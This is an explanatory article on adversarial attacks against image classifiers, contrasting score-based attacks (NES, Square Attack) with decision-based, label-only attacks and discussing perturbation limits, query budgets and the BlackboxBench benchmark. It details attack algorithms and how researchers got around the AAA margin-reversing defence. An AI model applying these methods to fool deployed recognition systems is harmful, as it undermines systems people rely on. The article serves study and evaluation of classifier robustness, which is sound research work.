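# Decision-based adversarial attacks: why they have no fixed perturbation ball and how their query budget is assessed

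## Adversarial images, distances and what an attacker can see

An adversarial attack on an image classifier alters an image so that the classifier labels it wrongly, usually by a change too small for a person to notice. In a decision-based attack, also called a "hard-label" or "label-only" attack, the attacker submits images and gets back one label for each, without seeing the classifier's weights or how confident it was. In a score-based attack, the attacker can't see the weights either, but the classifier also returns a probability or confidence score for every class.

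Attacks on classifiers are older than modern image recognition. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, notes in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that researchers had shown how to fool linear spam filters by 2004, and that two groups independently found an effective method against neural networks in 2013. Those methods were white-box attacks, meaning they needed full access to the model. In *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017) treated decision-based attacks as a separate category and built the first one that worked on large classifiers of natural photographs. Their main argument for the category was that deployed systems rarely reveal their scores.

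### From pixels to a label

To a classifier an image is a list of numbers. A colour image has three values per pixel, for red, green and blue, and researchers commonly rescale these from the usual range of 0 to 255 so that they run from 0 to 1. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, describe what happens next in two steps. A function F turns the d values of an image x into m scores, one per class, which are never negative and add up to 1. A second function C then picks the class with the largest score:

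C(x) = the class c for which F_c(x) is largest.

A classifier with three classes might give a photograph scores of 0.60 for tiger cat, 0.30 for lynx and 0.10 for bus, and so label it "tiger cat". If that label is correct, the photograph can serve as a clean image, the original that the attacker must stay close to. Evaluations normally use only images that the classifier labels correctly, since no attack is needed to make it mislabel the others.

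An untargeted attack succeeds if the model outputs any wrong label, such as "lynx" or "bus". A targeted attack succeeds only if the model outputs a wrong label that the attacker chose in advance, say "bus". Chen and colleagues express both goals through a margin S, which is above zero when the attack has succeeded. For an untargeted attack, S is the largest score among the wrong classes minus the score of the original class. For a targeted attack, S is the score of the target class minus the largest score among all the others. For the photograph above, the untargeted margin is 0.30 − 0.60 = −0.30, and the margin for the target "bus" is 0.10 − 0.60 = −0.50. Suppose a small change to the pixels moves the scores to tiger cat 0.40, lynx 0.45 and bus 0.15. The untargeted margin is now 0.45 − 0.40 = +0.05, so the untargeted attack has succeeded. The targeted margin is 0.15 − 0.45 = −0.30, so the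 targeted attack has not.

The images for which S is exactly zero form the decision boundary, the surface in image space where the predicted label changes, here from "tiger cat" to another class.

An adversarial image is one that the classifier gives the label the attacker wants, at any distance from the clean image. That label is wrong for the clean image but, as Brendel and colleagues point out in a footnote, a human may find that it makes perfect sense for the adversarial one. If the clean image is the tiger cat and the target label is "bus", an ordinary photograph of a bus that the classifier labels "bus" is adversarial, though it is useless to the attacker because it looks nothing like the cat. Papers differ in how they use the term. *GuidedRay* (Yuan, Shen and colleagues, 2026), a recent decision-based attack, calls the set of all images with the desired label the "adversarial region"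 and keeps "adversarial example" for images in that region that are also close enough to the clean one. Other papers include closeness in the definition of an adversarial image. Readers comparing papers need to know which definition each uses, because finding an adversarial image can be trivial under the wide definition but is the whole task under the narrow one.

### Distance and the perturbation ball

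Closeness needs a number. Write x for the clean image, x′ for the altered one, and x′ᵢ − xᵢ for the change in the i-th value. Two measures dominate the literature:

ℓ2 distance: ‖x′ − x‖₂ = √( Σᵢ (x′ᵢ − xᵢ)² )

ℓ∞ distance: ‖x′ − x‖∞ = maxᵢ |x′ᵢ − xᵢ|

The ℓ2 distance between two images is the ordinary straight-line distance in a space with one dimension for each image value, so it reflects changes across the whole image. The ℓ∞ distance is the largest change to any single value, so changing one value by 0.03 and changing all of them by 0.03 give the same ℓ∞ distance.

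The two can give very different impressions of one perturbation. Take ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and a classifier whose input is 224 × 224 pixels with three values each. That makes 150,528 values. If every one of them changes by 8/255, which is eight steps on the usual 256-level scale, the ℓ∞ distance is 8/255, or about 0.031. The ℓ2 distance is

√150,528 × 8/255 ≈ 388 × 0.0314 ≈ 12.2.

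Two standard white-box attacks often produce perturbations of this kind, in which every value has moved by the full amount allowed. Yuan and colleagues base their own search on this pattern.

An ℓ2 distance of 3 spread evenly over the same image changes each value by about 2/255, which is hard to see. But the attacker can also concentrate the change in a few pixels. Turning three black pixels white changes nine values by 1 each, which also gives an ℓ2 distance of √9 = 3, but the ℓ∞ distance is now 1, the largest possible. An ℓ2 distance also depends on image size. CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values per image, a forty-ninth of the ImageNet input. An ℓ2 distance of 3 spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image therefore changes each value seven times as much, by about 14/255. Distances for the same pair of images also differ by a factor of 255 depending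 on whether pixel values run from 0 to 255 or from 0 to 1. A reported distance means little without its norm, the image size and the pixel scale.

The perturbation ball is the set of all images within distance ε of the clean image, in a stated norm. It is round in ℓ2 but a box in ℓ∞, where each value may move by up to ε independently of the others. The corners of the box are the images in which every value has moved by exactly ε. With ε = 8/255 on the ImageNet input, the ℓ2 distance from the centre is 12.2 to each corner and 0.031 to the middle of each face.

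The ball is only a rough stand-in for "looks the same to a person", because the three white pixels and the faint even change are equally far from the original in ℓ2, though anyone would notice the white pixels sooner. It is useful because a computer can instantly check whether an image lies inside it. When an evaluator uses ε as a threshold, an adversarial image counts as a success only if it lies within the ball of radius ε around the original.

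### What comes back from a query

A query is one image that the attacker submits to the target model. How much the attacker learns from it depends on the system. *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023), a survey of 164 attacks that work without access to the model's internals, sorts the possibilities into three levels.

At the most informative level, the model returns its scores for all classes. The attacker can compute the margin S after every query and see whether a change helped. If the tiger cat's scores go from 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 to 0.50, 0.40, 0.10, the label is still "tiger cat", but the margin has risen from −0.30 to −0.10, so the attacker knows that this direction is worth pursuing.

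At the second level, the attacker sees scores for only the top k classes. Many commercial services work like this, because there is little reason to return a score for each of thousands of labels. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of Google's Cloud Vision service, which at the time returned up to ten classes with confidence scores that did not add up to 1.

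The third level is the label alone. In the example, the attacker sees "tiger cat" before the change and "tiger cat" after it, and learns nothing about the progress between. In Chen and colleagues' notation, the attacker has lost S and kept only its sign. A face-recognition system that answers "match" or "no match" is a case of this, and so is a photo application that tags pictures without scores. (Ilyas and colleagues use "label-only" a little more broadly, for a ranked list of k labels without scores. With k = 1 it is the decision-based setting.)

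Their experiments give some idea of what the missing information costs. They ran targeted attacks on an ImageNet classifier, with ε = 0.05 in ℓ∞ throughout, and varied what the attacker received:

| Feedback per query | Images | Success rate | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| All class probabilities | 1,000 | 99.2% | 11,550 |
| Top class and its probability | 1,000 | 93.6% | 49,624 |
| Top label only | 100 | 90% | 2.7 million |

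The median number of queries rose more than fiftyfold when the attacker saw no probabilities instead of one. All three rows come from variants of a single method, so the size of the gap depends on that method as much as on the settings. Later decision-based attacks need far fewer queries. Yuan and colleagues, for example, test their targeted attack at budgets between 500 and 5,000 queries.

More feedback does not guarantee a better attack. Suya and colleagues found only one earlier attack designed explicitly for top-k scores. They adapted a strong score-based attack to the case where the attacker sees the top class and its score, and it clearly outperformed that earlier attack. However, it mostly did worse than a decision-based attack that ignored the score. An attacker can always ignore a score, so in principle having one should not lead to a worse attack. It did here because researchers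 had put much more work into the label-only setting. The performance of current attacks is therefore not a reliable measure of how useful each kind of feedback is.

An evaluation can limit distance with a threshold ε and queries with a budget Q, the number of inputs the attacker may submit to the target model for one image. Real services charge for queries, cap their rate or may notice thousands of near-identical images, and NIST names reducing queries as the primary challenge for attacks of this kind. Yuan and colleagues include both limits in their definition of the attacker's task. Given a clean image and a target label t, the attacker must produce an image that the model labels t, at an ℓ∞ distance of at most ε from the clean image, within Q queries. The claim "the attack succeeded" is very hard to interpret without both numbers. If t is "bus" and there is no ε, any photograph that the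 model labels "bus" succeeds at the first query. An attack that takes ten million queries also looks as good as one that takes five hundred if there is no Q.

### The BlackboxBench benchmark

Attack papers use different models, images, thresholds and budgets, so their results are rarely comparable. To make them comparable, *BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023) reimplements many attacks in one code base and runs them under common conditions. The first version, from December 2023, covered 25 attacks that query the target. The revised version covers 29, 13 decision-based and 16 score-based, and a journal version by Zheng and colleagues appeared in 2025. The benchmark also includes 30 transfer-based attacks, in which the attacker never queries the target but crafts the image on a surrogate model that they own, hoping it will fool the target too.

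The query-based attacks use the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images and 1,000 ImageNet images, one from each class. They target six classifiers for CIFAR-10 and eight for ImageNet, including some trained on adversarial images to make them more robust. Each attack runs in up to four settings, untargeted or targeted, under the ℓ2 or ℓ∞ norm. An evaluation is one method run against one model on one dataset in one setting. The revised version reports 14,950 evaluations, of which 630 are for decision-based attacks, 988 for score-based attacks and the rest for transfer-based attacks.

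Zheng and colleagues set the thresholds for the query-based attacks in their main comparison at 0.03 in ℓ∞ and 3 in ℓ2. The two thresholds are not equivalent, because a change of 0.03 in every value of the ImageNet input has an ℓ2 length of about 11.6. They allow 10,000 queries for an untargeted attack and 100,000 for a targeted one, because with 10,000 most targeted attacks would fail to produce even one adversarial image within the threshold. For each attack they report the success rate, and the average and median number of queries over the images on which it succeeded.

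Zheng and colleagues tested whether one photograph per class was enough by repeating the ImageNet runs on five random draws of 1,000 images. The averages and the ranking of the methods barely changed. Results for single images within a class varied widely, so the benchmark is a better guide to how attacks compare on average than to how hard a particular image will be to attack. The comparison is also somewhat unfair, even with a common code base, because Zheng and colleagues ran most attacks in both norms, including some designed for only one.

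In one test, they varied the size of the ball, ε, from 1/255 to 32/255 and recorded how often each score-based attack succeeded. They excluded the thirteen decision-based attacks, arguing that these start from an image that is already adversarial and so have no comparable ball. Yet in the main comparison they report success rates for these attacks under the same bounds as the score-based ones, 0.03 and 3. It is unclear what the 0.03 limits if a decision-based attack has no ball.

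## How a score-based attack searches inside a fixed ball

In a score-based attack, a threshold such as 0.03 is the perturbation limit ε. The evaluator picks ε and a norm before the attack starts, and the attacker may then use only images inside the resulting perturbation ball. Any adversarial image in the ball counts as a success. This is the fixed-limit formulation of the attacker's task.

In *BlackboxBench*, Zheng and colleagues write it as a single quantity that the attacker tries to minimise over altered images x′:

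ξ(x′) + max(0, Δ(x′))

The term ξ is a penalty that keeps the search inside the ball. It is zero for any image inside the ball and infinite for any image outside, so no improvement in the rest of the objective can offset it. In practice, an attack never computes this penalty because it projects every image into the ball before submitting it.

The margin loss Δ is Chen and colleagues' margin S with the sign reversed, so the attacker now tries to lower it. In an untargeted attack, Δ is the true class's score minus the highest score among the other classes. For the tiger cat, Δ starts at 0.30.

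The max(0, Δ) part means that a margin loss below zero counts as zero. Suppose two images in the ball both get the label "lynx", one by a hair and the other with near certainty. Both have the value 0. An image at the edge of the ball also does as well as one near the centre. Since no image can score below 0, the attack can stop at its first success, and the number of queries it has used by then is its cost for that image. (A value of exactly 0 could also be a tie between two classes. Fu, Guo and Luo (2026), in *Dashed Line Defense*, avoid the problem by requiring a margin loss below zero.)

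Fu and colleagues give the standard loop for such an attack:

1. Start from the clean image and note its margin loss.
2. Generate a new candidate inside the ball.
3. Query the candidate. If its margin loss is lower than the current image's, keep it. Otherwise discard it.
4. Repeat until the margin loss is negative or the query budget is spent.

Attacks differ mostly in how they generate the candidate, and some spend many queries on that step alone.

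### Query-limited NES

A white-box attacker can compute the gradient, which shows how to change each image value so that a chosen score rises fastest. Ilyas and colleagues estimate it from queries instead, with a technique called natural evolution strategies (NES). Their attack is targeted, and it follows the probability of the target class, P, rather than the margin loss. Each round goes as follows:

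1. Draw a random vector u, with one number per image value, from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
2. Query two images on opposite sides of the current one, x′ + σu and x′ − σu, where σ is a small constant, and note P for each.
3. Do this for n different vectors and combine the results into a gradient estimate:

   g = (1 / 2nσ) × Σᵢ [P(x′ + σuᵢ) − P(x′ − σuᵢ)] uᵢ

4. Move every image value by a fixed step η, up where g is positive and down where it is negative.
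5. Project the result back into the ball. In ℓ∞ this means clipping any value that has moved more than ε from the clean image.

For example, suppose an image has only two values, σ = 0.001, and the target probability is currently 0.1. The first vector is (1.0, −0.5), and its two queries return 0.1002 and 0.0998. The difference of 0.0004, divided by 2σ, is 0.2, so this pair contributes 0.2 × (1.0, −0.5) = (0.2, −0.1). On its own, this pair would lead the attack to raise the first value and lower the second. The next vector is (0.4, 1.2), and its queries return 0.10036 and 0.09964, so it contributes 0.36 × (0.4, 1.2) = (0.144, 0.432). The average of the two contributions is (0.172, 0.166), so the attack raises both values by η. The true gradient in this example is (0.3, 0.2), but the estimate's inaccurate magnitudes don't affect the step because it uses only the signs, which are correct.

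The opposite pairs matter because the probability at the current image cancels out of the difference. If the attacker queried only one side, each vector would be multiplied by about 0.1 / 0.001 = 100 in the sum, and noise would hide the useful part, 0.2 or 0.36, unless the attacker averaged over many vectors.

Ilyas and colleagues used σ = 0.001, η = 0.01, ε = 0.05 and 50 queries per gradient estimate, which makes 25 pairs. Their classifier's input has 299 × 299 × 3 values, so measuring the effect of each value separately, at two queries each, would take 536,406 queries for one gradient. The 50-query estimate is less accurate because it can only be a combination of 25 random vectors in a space of 268,203 dimensions. The attack compensates by taking many steps. At 50 queries a step, its median of 11,550 queries corresponds to 231 steps.

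Five steps of 0.01 in the same direction can move a value from the clean image to the edge of the ball. Clipping cancels any movement past the edge. If a value was 0.40 in the clean image and is now 0.446, a step up would take it to 0.456, and clipping returns it to 0.45. Most of the 231 steps therefore can't take the image further away overall, but they change which values go up and which go down.

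The estimate requires the probability of the target class at every query. Ilyas and colleagues used the same estimator to build variants for attackers who get less information from the model, but these variants have to start from a different image.

### Square Attack

*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) is a random search that uses no gradient. It changes part of the image at random, keeps the change if the margin loss falls, and otherwise undoes it.

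In the ℓ∞ version, the attack searches the corners of the ball, where every value has moved by exactly +ε or −ε (or as far as the limits of 0 and 1 allow). It starts by adding vertical stripes one pixel wide to the clean image, choosing +ε or −ε at random for each stripe in each colour channel. The first query is therefore already as far from the clean image as the ball permits.

At each later iteration, the attack picks a square at a random position and a random sign for each colour channel. It adds +2ε or −2ε, according to the sign, to every value in the square and clips the result to the ball. If the sign is plus, a value at −ε moves to +ε, while a value already at +ε would move to +3ε and is clipped back to +ε. The whole square therefore ends up at +ε in that channel, and the image is still at a corner of the ball. The attack then uses one query to decide whether to keep the change.

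The squares shrink on a fixed schedule, so the attack can form a rough pattern quickly with large squares and then refine it with small ones. Each square initially covers 5% of the image, which is 50 pixels a side on a 224 × 224 input. With a budget of 10,000 iterations, the area halves after 10, 50, 200, 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000 iterations, which brings the side down to 3 pixels.

The shape of the change strongly affects how many queries the attack needs. Andriushchenko and colleagues tested variants on ResNet-50, a common ImageNet classifier, with ε = 0.05. The attack needed 401 queries on average when it changed randomly scattered pixels, each with its own sign. Changing the same number of pixels in a square reduced the average to 153, and using one sign per colour channel reduced it to 73. They attribute the advantage of squares to the network's first layer, which applies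 small square filters across the image. A square patch of uniform change completely fills more of these filters than any other shape of the same area. Their convergence proof covers only the slower variant with separate signs, and it ignores the ball. The evidence for the faster final version is empirical but strong, as ten runs with different random seeds averaged 72 queries with a standard deviation of only 2.

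In an ℓ2 ball, a larger change in one place leaves less room for change elsewhere, so the ℓ2 version picks two square windows, removes the perturbation from one and uses the freed distance to enlarge the perturbation in the other. If the perturbations in the two windows have ℓ2 lengths of 1.2 and 0.9, the one that remains can grow to √(1.2² + 0.9²) = 1.5 without changing the total distance. On ResNet-50, this search took a median of 170 queries at ε = 5, compared with 11 for the ℓ∞ version at ε = 0.05, though the two balls are not equivalent.

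For targeted attacks, Andriushchenko and colleagues replaced the margin loss with cross-entropy, which rewards a higher target score relative to all the other classes together. They suspected that with 1,000 classes the strongest competitor keeps changing, so that a step against one competitor undoes a step against another. With cross-entropy, the ℓ∞ attack succeeded on all 1,000 images at ε = 0.05, with a median of 2,859 queries. That is about a quarter of the NES median for the same network design and ε, although the two papers sampled their images and target classes separately.

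### How the margin guides the search

Suppose Square Attack runs on the tiger cat and the classifier returns these scores, which are invented for illustration:

| Query | Tiger cat | Lynx | Bus | Margin loss | Label | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean image | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.30 | tiger cat | start |
| 1: stripes | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.12 | 0.22 | tiger cat | keep |
| 2: square A | 0.58 | 0.31 | 0.11 | 0.27 | tiger cat | discard |
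| 3: square B | 0.49 | 0.37 | 0.14 | 0.12 | tiger cat | keep |
| 4: square C | 0.48 | 0.34 | 0.18 | 0.14 | tiger cat | discard |
| 5: square D | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.15 | 0.03 | tiger cat | keep |
| 6: square E | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.13 | −0.03 | lynx | stop |

The label stays the same for five queries while the margin loss falls from 0.30 to 0.03. Square C lowers the score of the true class, but the attack discards it because the score of lynx, the closest competitor, falls more. Real runs look similar on images that take many queries. Andriushchenko and colleagues examined such images after 10, 100 and 500 iterations and found that the loss fell gradually, with few large drops from a single square.

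Some defences exploit this dependence by reporting a false margin while leaving the label alone. Fu and colleagues describe one called Adversarial Attack on Attackers (AAA). Its simplest version divides the possible margins into intervals of length τ and reverses the order inside each:

reported margin = 2τ⌊Δ/τ⌋ + τ − Δ

where ⌊Δ/τ⌋ is Δ/τ rounded down. With τ = 0.1, the true margin of 0.22 after the stripes becomes 0.28, and the 0.27 after square A becomes 0.23. The attack would now keep square A, which is a step backwards.

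An attacker who knows about this can accept higher margins instead of lower ones. A later version of AAA mixes rising and falling stretches to prevent that, but Fu and colleagues got around it by switching between the two rules whenever the search stalled. This lowered the share of images that the defended model still classified correctly under attack from 61.7% to 41.5%. Their own defence breaks the reported margin into short, disconnected pieces so that neither rule is reliable. They point out that none of these defences affects a decision-based attack, because the labels and the decision boundary don't change.

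### What happens when ε changes

Zheng and colleagues tested score-based attacks at different values of ε. At 1/255, the highest success rate was 0.31, and Parsimonious Attack, which also searches the corners of the ball but with squares on a fixed grid, reached 0.27. At 32/255, NES reached 0.79 and every other score-based attack reached 1.00.

Some increase is expected, because every ball contains all the smaller balls around the same clean image. An adversarial image within 1/255 is also within 32/255, so a larger ε can add adversarial images but never remove them. The evaluator therefore sets much of the difficulty by choosing ε, before the attack makes its first query. For Parsimonious Attack, the choice of ε made a difference of 73 percentage points, while at 1/255 the attack was only 4 points behind the best in the benchmark.

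MCG, which uses a surrogate model, has the top result at 1/255. Square Attack, which uses none, also has a success rate of 0.31 there in Zheng and colleagues' results, although they conclude that surrogate-assisted attacks do better at every ε. Success rates don't distinguish the attacks at 32/255 either, because nearly all of them reach 1.00. That perturbation is one eighth of the full pixel range, and Andriushchenko and colleagues already describe perturbations of 0.05, or about 13/255, as visible.

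NES's success rate of 0.79 at 32/255 has a different cause from the low rates at 1/255. The other attacks found an adversarial image in the 32/255 ball for every clean image, so NES failed there because it ran out of queries. When an attack fails in a small ball, the evaluator usually can't tell whether the search was too slow or the ball contained no adversarial image.

Allowing more queries can hint at whether a failed attack missed an adversarial image in the ball or there was none to find. In *Superpixel Attack*, Oe, Yamamura and colleagues (2025) ran several random-search attacks on 19 ImageNet models with ε = 4/255. On an ordinary ResNet-50, raising the limit for Square Attack from 100 to 1,000 iterations increased the success rate from 47.6% to 84.6%. On a ResNet-50 trained to resist attacks, the same change increased it only from 40.4% to 46.7%. These rates include images that the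 model got wrong before the attack, so they overstate what the attack achieved, but the gains are still informative. For most of the remaining images, the robust model's ball either contains no adversarial image or contains one that is hard to find. Square Attack did miss some, because Oe and colleagues reached 50.2% with their own method, which replaces the squares with patches that follow the colours of the image.

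Query counts depend on ε as well. Andriushchenko and colleagues ran the untargeted ℓ∞ attack at two thresholds, with these results:

| Model | Median queries, ε = 0.05 | Failure rate | Median queries, ε = 4/255 | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG | 1 | 0.0% | 115 | 0.5% |
| ResNet-50 | 11 | 0.0% | 213 | 0.3% |
| Inception v3 | 24 | 0.3% | 391 | 5.4% |

The median of 1 for VGG means that the random stripes alone were enough for at least half the images. At 4/255, a radius about a third as large, the median rose to 115. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026), a paper on another defence against score-based attacks, says that strong score-based attacks need "dozens of queries" while decision-based attacks need thousands. For Square Attack, "dozens" is fair at 0.05 but too low at 4/255.

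An evaluator also learns little about a smaller ε from a run at a larger one. In Square Attack, ε determines the strength of the stripes and of every square, so a successful run at 16/255 normally ends exactly 16/255 from the clean image, even if 5/255 would have been enough. To find out whether the attack would also succeed at 8/255, the evaluator has to run it again with that ε. Other score-based attacks that search inside a ball also need a separate run for each ε, but a few work without a ball.

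## Why a decision-based attack starts from a misclassified image

In the Square Attack run on the tiger cat, the label didn't change until the sixth query. Without the margins, the attacker couldn't have distinguished squares B and D, which helped, from squares A and C, which didn't, and would have had no reason to keep B and D.

### Labels around the clean image

Cheng, Le and colleagues (2018), in *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack*, describe the difficulty as having to minimise a step function. Suppose the attacker wants the label "bus" and counts it as 1 and every other label as 0. This function is 0 everywhere around the clean image and jumps to 1 at the boundary, so there is no slope near the clean image for an attack to follow.

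The NES attack relies on the difference in probability between paired queries. If the attacker replaces the probabilities with 1 for a successful attack and 0 otherwise, both queries in a pair near the clean image return 0, so their difference is also 0. After 50 queries, the estimated gradient is still zero for every value in the image. Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks*, conclude that a decision-based attack must search only the narrow region around the decision boundary, because the label rarely changes anywhere else.

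How much a reply is worth depends on how predictable it is. If a share p of the attacker's queries would come back as adversarial, one reply carries on average

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits.

If a query succeeds with probability p, the reply carries on average 1 bit of information when p is one half, 0.08 bits when p is 1%, and 0.00002 bits when p is one in a million. The classifier may have 1,000 labels, but the attack uses only whether the returned label counts as a success. Close to the clean image, p is practically zero. On the decision boundary, a small random change is about as likely to land on one side as on the other, so each reply can carry a full bit.

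*Sign-OPT* (2019), another decision-based attack, gives a simple example of such a bit. The attacker moves a distance λ from the clean image in a chosen direction and queries the model on the image at that point. The boundary in that direction is farther away than λ if the label is unchanged, and nearer if it has changed.

### A flat boundary in 150,528 dimensions

An attacker who tries many small random changes to the clean image is very unlikely to cross the boundary, at least if the boundary is flat, because the image has so many dimensions.

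Suppose an ImageNet input with 150,528 values lies at an ℓ2 distance r from the nearest boundary, and the boundary is flat. Only movement at right angles to the boundary brings the image closer to it. This is one of 150,528 mutually perpendicular directions in which a random step of length L has a component. The squares of the components add up to L², so a typical component is L/√150,528, or about L/388. The component towards the boundary is as likely to be negative as positive, and in so many dimensions it closely follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation L/388. The step crosses the boundary if this component is larger than r.

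| Length of the random step | Deviation needed to cross | Share of steps that cross |
|---|---|---|
| 2r | 194 standard deviations | less than 1 in 10^8,000 |
| 100r | 3.9 | about 1 in 19,000 |
| 194r | 2 | 2.3% |
| 388r | 1 | 16% |

A step of length 2r in the right direction is twice as long as it needs to be. A random step of that length crosses only if at least half its length lies along one dimension out of 150,528, which is too unlikely to happen within any query budget. At 388r, about one random step in six crosses, but the perturbation is then 388 times longer than necessary. This agrees with Brendel and colleagues' remark that searching along a random line from the clean image is technically a decision-based attack, but produces perturbations orders of magnitude larger than those of other methods.

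Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, put the same relation into a formula. If random noise with standard deviation σ per value makes a classifier with a flat boundary mislabel a share μ of the noisy images, the boundary is at a distance

r = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a number of standard deviations. For μ = 16% it is −1, so r = σ, and noise of that strength has a total length of about 388σ on the ImageNet input. In their own example, a classifier mislabels 1% of images at σ = 0.1, which puts the boundary 0.23 away. With three dimensions, a typical noisy image would be only 0.17 from the clean one. With the 3,072 dimensions of CIFAR-10 it is 5.54 away, 24 times as far as the boundary.

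The same geometry determines how close to the boundary an attack has to be before labels become useful. For an image at distance s from the boundary and random probes of length δ, Chen and colleagues bound the share of probes that cross it by

(2/c) exp(−c²/2), with c = √(d − 2) × s/δ,

where d is the number of image values. With probes of length 1, an ImageNet image about 0.013 from the boundary has c = 5, and at most 1.5 probes in a million cross. For about one in six to cross, the image has to be within roughly 0.0026. An attack that wants informative labels therefore has to find the boundary quite precisely first.

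### What the flat model leaves out

Real boundaries are not flat, so Ford and colleagues tested how well the flat-boundary model predicts the distance to the nearest error. For each test image, they found the noise level at which a network mislabelled 1% of noisy copies, then compared the distance predicted from that level with the distance to the nearest error that a white-box attack could find. On several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks, the two distances were close for most images.

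One of the paper's examples shows a limit of the flat model, which describes one boundary at a time, while a classifier with 1,000 classes can have many boundaries near the same image. For a photograph of a panda, noise produced the label "miniature poodle" in 0.1% of draws, from which the formula predicts an error at a distance of 0.246. A targeted white-box attack found one at 0.189, which is reasonably close, but an untargeted attack found an image labelled "indri", a kind of lemur, at 0.024.

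Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) proved in *Robustness of classifiers* that the factor of √d also holds for curved boundaries if the curvature is small enough. They mainly tested a milder case, in which the attacker can choose the best direction within a random m-dimensional subspace. The theory then predicts a perturbation of length √(d/m) × r, or 10r for a subspace with a hundredth of the dimensions. On two ImageNet networks, the average length was within 4% of the prediction. This is good evidence for subspaces but weaker evidence for a single random direction. Their curvature estimate, taken from two-dimensional slices, was small enough for the theorem to apply to subspaces with about a thousandth of the dimensions. For the theorem to apply to a single direction on a 150,528-value input, the boundary would have to be at least 150 times flatter than that.

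Curvature matters so much for a single direction because the steps are so long. A random step of length 388r moves the image almost 388r sideways. Over that distance, a boundary that curves like a sphere of radius R departs from a flat surface by about (388r)²/(2R), which equals r when R is 75,000r. Even this slight curvature raises the share of steps that cross the boundary from 16% to about 50% if the boundary bends towards the clean image, and lowers it to 2.3% if it bends away. Over a step of length 2r, the same curvature shifts the boundary by less than r/30,000. The 16% is therefore only a rough guide for real networks, but the conclusion about short random steps is much more reliable.

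The model also assumes noise with no structure. Square Attack starts with stripes that are random but structured, and at ε = 0.05 those stripes alone fooled VGG on at least half the images. Networks are evidently more sensitive to some patterns than to others, and a decision-based attack can exploit this. Xu and colleagues tested a version of their attack that draws its random vectors from a coarser 56 × 56 grid, which has 9,408 dimensions. If the shortest path lay entirely within that subspace, a random vector's typical component along the path would be 1/97 of the vector's length instead of 1/388. A randomly chosen subspace would not give this improvement, because most of the shortest path would lie outside it. Against a Swin Transformer, an image classifier with the 224 × 224 input, the coarser vectors reduced the mean ℓ2 distance after 10,000 untargeted queries from 7.21 to 3.99. The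 coarse grid must therefore contain a disproportionate share of the useful directions.

Finally, pixel values must stay between 0 and 1, so the longest steps in the table may not produce valid images. Unstructured noise of length 388r has a standard deviation of r in each value. Chen and colleagues' untargeted attack reached a median ℓ2 distance of 0.84 on an ImageNet ResNet after 20,000 queries. If r were 0.84, noise of length 388r would push more than half the values of a mid-grey image below 0 or above 1, and clipping them would shorten the step and change its direction.

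### Objective and constraint change places

A decision-based attack starts from an adversarial image, one that the model already misclassifies. Brendel and colleagues assume that the attacker knows at least one such image, however far it is from the clean one. The model labels the two images differently, so any continuous path between them must cross a decision boundary. The attacker can then look for adversarial images closer to the clean one.

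This is the minimum-distance formulation of the task:

minimise ‖x′ − x‖ over all images x′ that are adversarial.

The fixed-limit formulation can be written in the same way:

minimise max(0, Δ(x′)) over all images x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε.

A score-based attack keeps the image within a fixed distance of the original and tries to push the classifier's scores toward a misclassification. A decision-based attack swaps the objective and the constraint, so it requires the image to stay misclassified and tries to reduce its distance from the original.

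Using distance as the objective and misclassification as the constraint suits an attacker who sees only labels. The search needs an objective that shows small improvements, and the attacker can compute the distance exactly without a query because they have both images. The constraint is either met or not, and a label is enough to check it. Brendel and colleagues point out that almost any criterion can replace misclassification, such as the original class dropping out of the top k, provided that the attacker can find a first image that meets it.

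| | Fixed-limit formulation | Minimum-distance formulation |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity to reduce | margin loss | distance from the clean image |
| Condition on each accepted image | distance at most ε | adversarial label |
| Needed before the search | ε and a norm | an adversarial image and a norm |
| Natural end of the search | first adversarial image | none |

An attacker who sees scores can also minimise distance, and Suya and colleagues note that some white-box and score-based attacks do this. But an attacker who sees only labels has a much stronger reason to minimise distance.

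Here is how the start of a targeted run might look, with invented numbers. The clean image is the tiger cat, the target label is "bus", and the starting image is a photograph of a bus:

| Query | Distance from the clean image | Label | Result | Smallest adversarial distance so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: bus photograph | 90 | bus | start | 90 |
| 2: candidate A | 45 | tiger cat | discard | 90 |
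| 3: candidate B | 67 | bus | keep | 67 |
| 4: candidate C | 56 | lynx | discard | 67 |
| 5: candidate D | 62 | bus | keep | 62 |
| 6: candidate E | 60 | bus | keep | 60 |

The attack rejects candidates A and C because they don't have the target label, even though they are closer to the clean image than any image it keeps. Every image it keeps is adversarial, so the attacker can stop after any query and still have an adversarial image. A score-based attack that stops early usually hasn't found one.

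Because the attack starts from a misclassified image, its success rate is 100% from the first row if there is no condition on distance. The run also has no obvious end, because the smallest possible distance is unknown. A decision-based attack normally continues until it has used up its query budget or the improvements become negligible, and neither stopping rule requires a radius.

### Is the perturbation ball "no longer applicable"?

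Decision-based attacks start their search from an adversarial image, so Zheng and colleagues called the perturbation ball "no longer applicable" to these attacks and left them out of the test of ε in *BlackboxBench*.

One can test the claim that decision-based attacks have no fixed perturbation ball by changing the radius ε and checking whether the attack submits different queries. In Square Attack, changing ε from 1/255 to 32/255 changes every query after the clean image. In Brendel and colleagues' Boundary Attack, the starting image, the candidates and the rule for accepting them don't depend on a radius, so the queries would be identical with the same random seed. (Their paper does use the letter ε, but for the relative size of a step towards the clean image.) The claim is therefore correct about the search procedure, except for a few decision-based attacks that work to a fixed limit.

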